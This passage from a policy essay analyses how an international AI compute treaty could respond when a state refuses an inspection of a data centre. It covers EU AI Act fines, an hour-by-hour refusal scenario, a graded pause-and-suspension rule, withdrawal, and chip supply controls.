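Baker and colleagues set no deadlines for these steps. Deadlines would matter at least as much as the order of the steps for a refused inspection. If requests for clarification took a week, a 10,000-chip cluster could finish almost six forbidden runs before anyone considered a pause.

### Fines under the EU's AI Act

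The European Union already penalizes companies that refuse to give regulators access to a general-purpose AI model. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate such a model to check whether a company complies, if the company's documents are not enough to establish this, or to investigate serious risks. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a software interface or other technical means. The demand must state the reasons for it and set a deadline.

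If a company intentionally or negligently fails to give the Commission access to its model, Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows a fine of up to 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to breaches of the company's main duties under the Act, so it cannot lower its maximum fine by refusing access. The actual fines could still differ because the Commission must consider how serious each breach was and how long it lasted, so a company hiding a grave breach might expect a smaller fine for refusing access than for the breach itself.

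The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether they change companies' behaviour. The fines share the main advantage of the American audit law, because the Commission controls access to a market that the companies want.

This arrangement would be hard to turn into a treaty between states. Article 92 gives the Commission access to a model but not to the data centre where a company trained it. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which is the AI that rival governments would most want to inspect.

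### One refusal, hour by hour

Suppose a government has declared a military data centre with 10,000 H100s, which it says run existing models to analyse satellite pictures. A whistleblower reports that the centre is about to train a forbidden model. The Council orders an inspection. Six hours later, the government refuses to admit foreigners because of military secrets. The 24-hour deadline passes. After three days, the government opens the doors, and the inspectors find the chips but no logs for that week.

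| View of refusal | Hour 6, the government refuses | Hour 24, the deadline passes | Hour 72, inspectors find no logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It counts as noncompliance | No effect yet | Council presumes a violation | Government must clear itself without logs |
| It is evidence | Council asks for reasons | Council weighs the refusal with the report | Missing logs add to the suspicion |
| It can be justified | Council offers managed access | Excuse fails if the government rejected the offer | Government must explain the missing logs |
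| It carries a fixed penalty | No effect yet | Penalty begins | Penalty ends unless it also covers lost logs |

If the training run began at hour 0, it would finish at about hour 28, and calling the government noncompliant at hour 24 would not stop the run. A presumption of violation would also be harder to rebut than in a nuclear dispute. North Korea removed one suspicion in 1992 with a single visit, but the government in our example cannot show what its chips did last week by opening the building today. If it was innocent but had carelessly lost the logs, the presumption could last indefinitely.

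A council that weighed the refusal as evidence would treat this government more fairly, but it would have to decide quickly. If it took 16 days, as the IAEA Board did over North Korea, the data centre could complete 13 forbidden runs.

The claim of military secrecy is plausible, and it justifies keeping foreigners away from the satellite pictures but not keeping the chips running. The government could switch the chips off and let monitors confirm this at the power line without revealing what the centre does. If it refused, it could argue that it needed the chips for defence, but it could no longer rely on secrecy alone.

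The government could pay a fine at hour 24 and finish the run, just as it could after a finding of noncompliance. A mandatory shutdown would stop the run at 86 percent. But staff could save the unfinished model and continue training later, so inspectors would also need to keep control of the files or the chips.

### A graded rule

An agreement could combine parts of all four views. The following rule is only an illustration, with invented deadlines:

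- Preserve evidence from hour 0. The state stops all deletion at the site, gives the inspecting body hashes of the logs and models, and lets monitors watch the gates, the power supply and the network connection.
- Offer managed access by hour 12. The state admits the inspectors or accepts a substitute that answers their question, such as a test that reveals only whether the chips trained a large model.
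- Pause the cluster at hour 24. If inspectors still have no answer, the operator switches off the chips, and the monitors confirm that they stay off.
- Suspend chip supply after seven days. The other parties stop selling AI chips to the state until the inspection is complete.

The technical body would apply each step without a finding that the state had trained a forbidden model. The Council could still treat the refusal as evidence against the state. Destroying files after hour 0 would need its own penalty, at least as severe as the one for forbidden training, because otherwise a violator would have good reason to delete them.

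The pause would cost a government little. At $2 an hour for each H100, a price that Baker and colleagues use in an estimate, switching off 10,000 chips costs $480,000 a day. No government would expose a secret weapons project to save that amount. But the pause still removes the benefit of waiting, because the violator cannot finish the run or clean up the evidence while the chips are off and the files are frozen. The violator may still refuse indefinitely, so the rule also needs the suspension of supply.

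One day is too long for the largest clusters, since 100,000 H100s could pass the training limit in under three hours. Inspectors are unlikely to arrive that quickly. The draft treaty suggests only that they should be able to reach a declared cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. It also allows the technical body to slow the connections between chips, which makes large-scale training impractical but still lets the chips run finished models. For very large clusters, an agreement could require this slowdown from hour 0. Scher and colleagues base the method on the algorithms of 2025, so inspectors would have to check that it still worked.

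#### Abusive requests

A rival might request inspections to disrupt a competitor or see its technology. Under the graded rule, a party that admits inspectors or accepts a substitute avoids the pause, so the rival can impose only the burden of the visit. For a very large cluster, that burden would include slower connections from hour 0. An annual limit would keep the total down, and a council could reject requests without a credible basis.

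The draft treaty's Council could not screen inspection requests impartially, because its only members are the United States and China. If one accused the other and both stood aside, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires of states in a dispute, the Council would have no members left. If neither stood aside, each could veto any decision. The treaty would need more Council members or a panel of outside experts to screen requests.

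#### Honest outages

A fire or cooling failure may make a data centre unsafe to enter, but it does not excuse an operator from pausing the chips. A hall without power cannot train a model, and a meter outside can confirm that the power is off. If the operator says a fire has closed the building but the meter shows the power use of 10,000 chips working normally, the excuse is false.

Lost files are harder to judge because a real computer failure and a deliberate deletion can look alike afterwards. Hashes would prove only that the files had existed. An automatic penalty would sometimes punish operators for accidents, so it is better to weigh the evidence in these cases. An operator that had kept a copy its own staff could not alter would have a strong defence.

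A pause can also harm people outside the dispute. If hospitals depend on the data centre, the operator could slow the connections between chips instead of switching the chips off, so that the hospitals could keep using finished models.

#### Withdrawal

The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice from a party that wants to leave. During that year, the party must give up its covered clusters or, under supervision, make them permanently unusable. If it kept a single cluster of 10,000 H100s running instead, it could complete about 300 forbidden runs before the notice expired. A pause should therefore continue after a state announces its withdrawal. But North Korea's example suggests that a departing state may turn the monitors away.

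Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest stronger measures. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. Chips could also be made to require regular approval from several countries to keep working, or the parties could keep important clusters in third countries. These measures would not depend on the departing state's cooperation, but reliable controls inside chips may take two to five years to develop.

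Such controls would also give one country power over a rival's hospitals, companies and perhaps armed forces, so a government might refuse to join an agreement that included them. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with verification tools that can also enforce penalties, and suggest precautions such as requiring several parties to approve their use.

#### A great power that refuses

Suspending chip supply would put the most pressure on a country that imports its chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. But a suspension would work slowly, because the country could keep using its existing chips for years.

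Smuggling would weaken the suspension further. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He argues that restricting AI without offering a supervised alternative drives activity to places where nobody can audit it. The graded rule partly addresses this by restoring supply once inspectors have finished, though a state that expected more disputes might still build a secret reserve.

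The United States and China would be much harder to penalize. Nvidia is an American company, and Taiwan and the Netherlands seem very unlikely to cut off the United States over a refused inspection. China has a growing chip industry. Both countries would also have a veto on the Council, so either could stop the technical body from ordering a pause.

Each government could still threaten to resume its own training if the other refused an inspection. That threat would be credible, but carrying it out would end the restraint the agreement was meant to secure. An automatic report to all parties would be a safer first response. If the technical body had to report at hour 24 that it could not verify a cluster, the other government would have a warning and some time to negotiate before deciding whether to abandon the limits itself.
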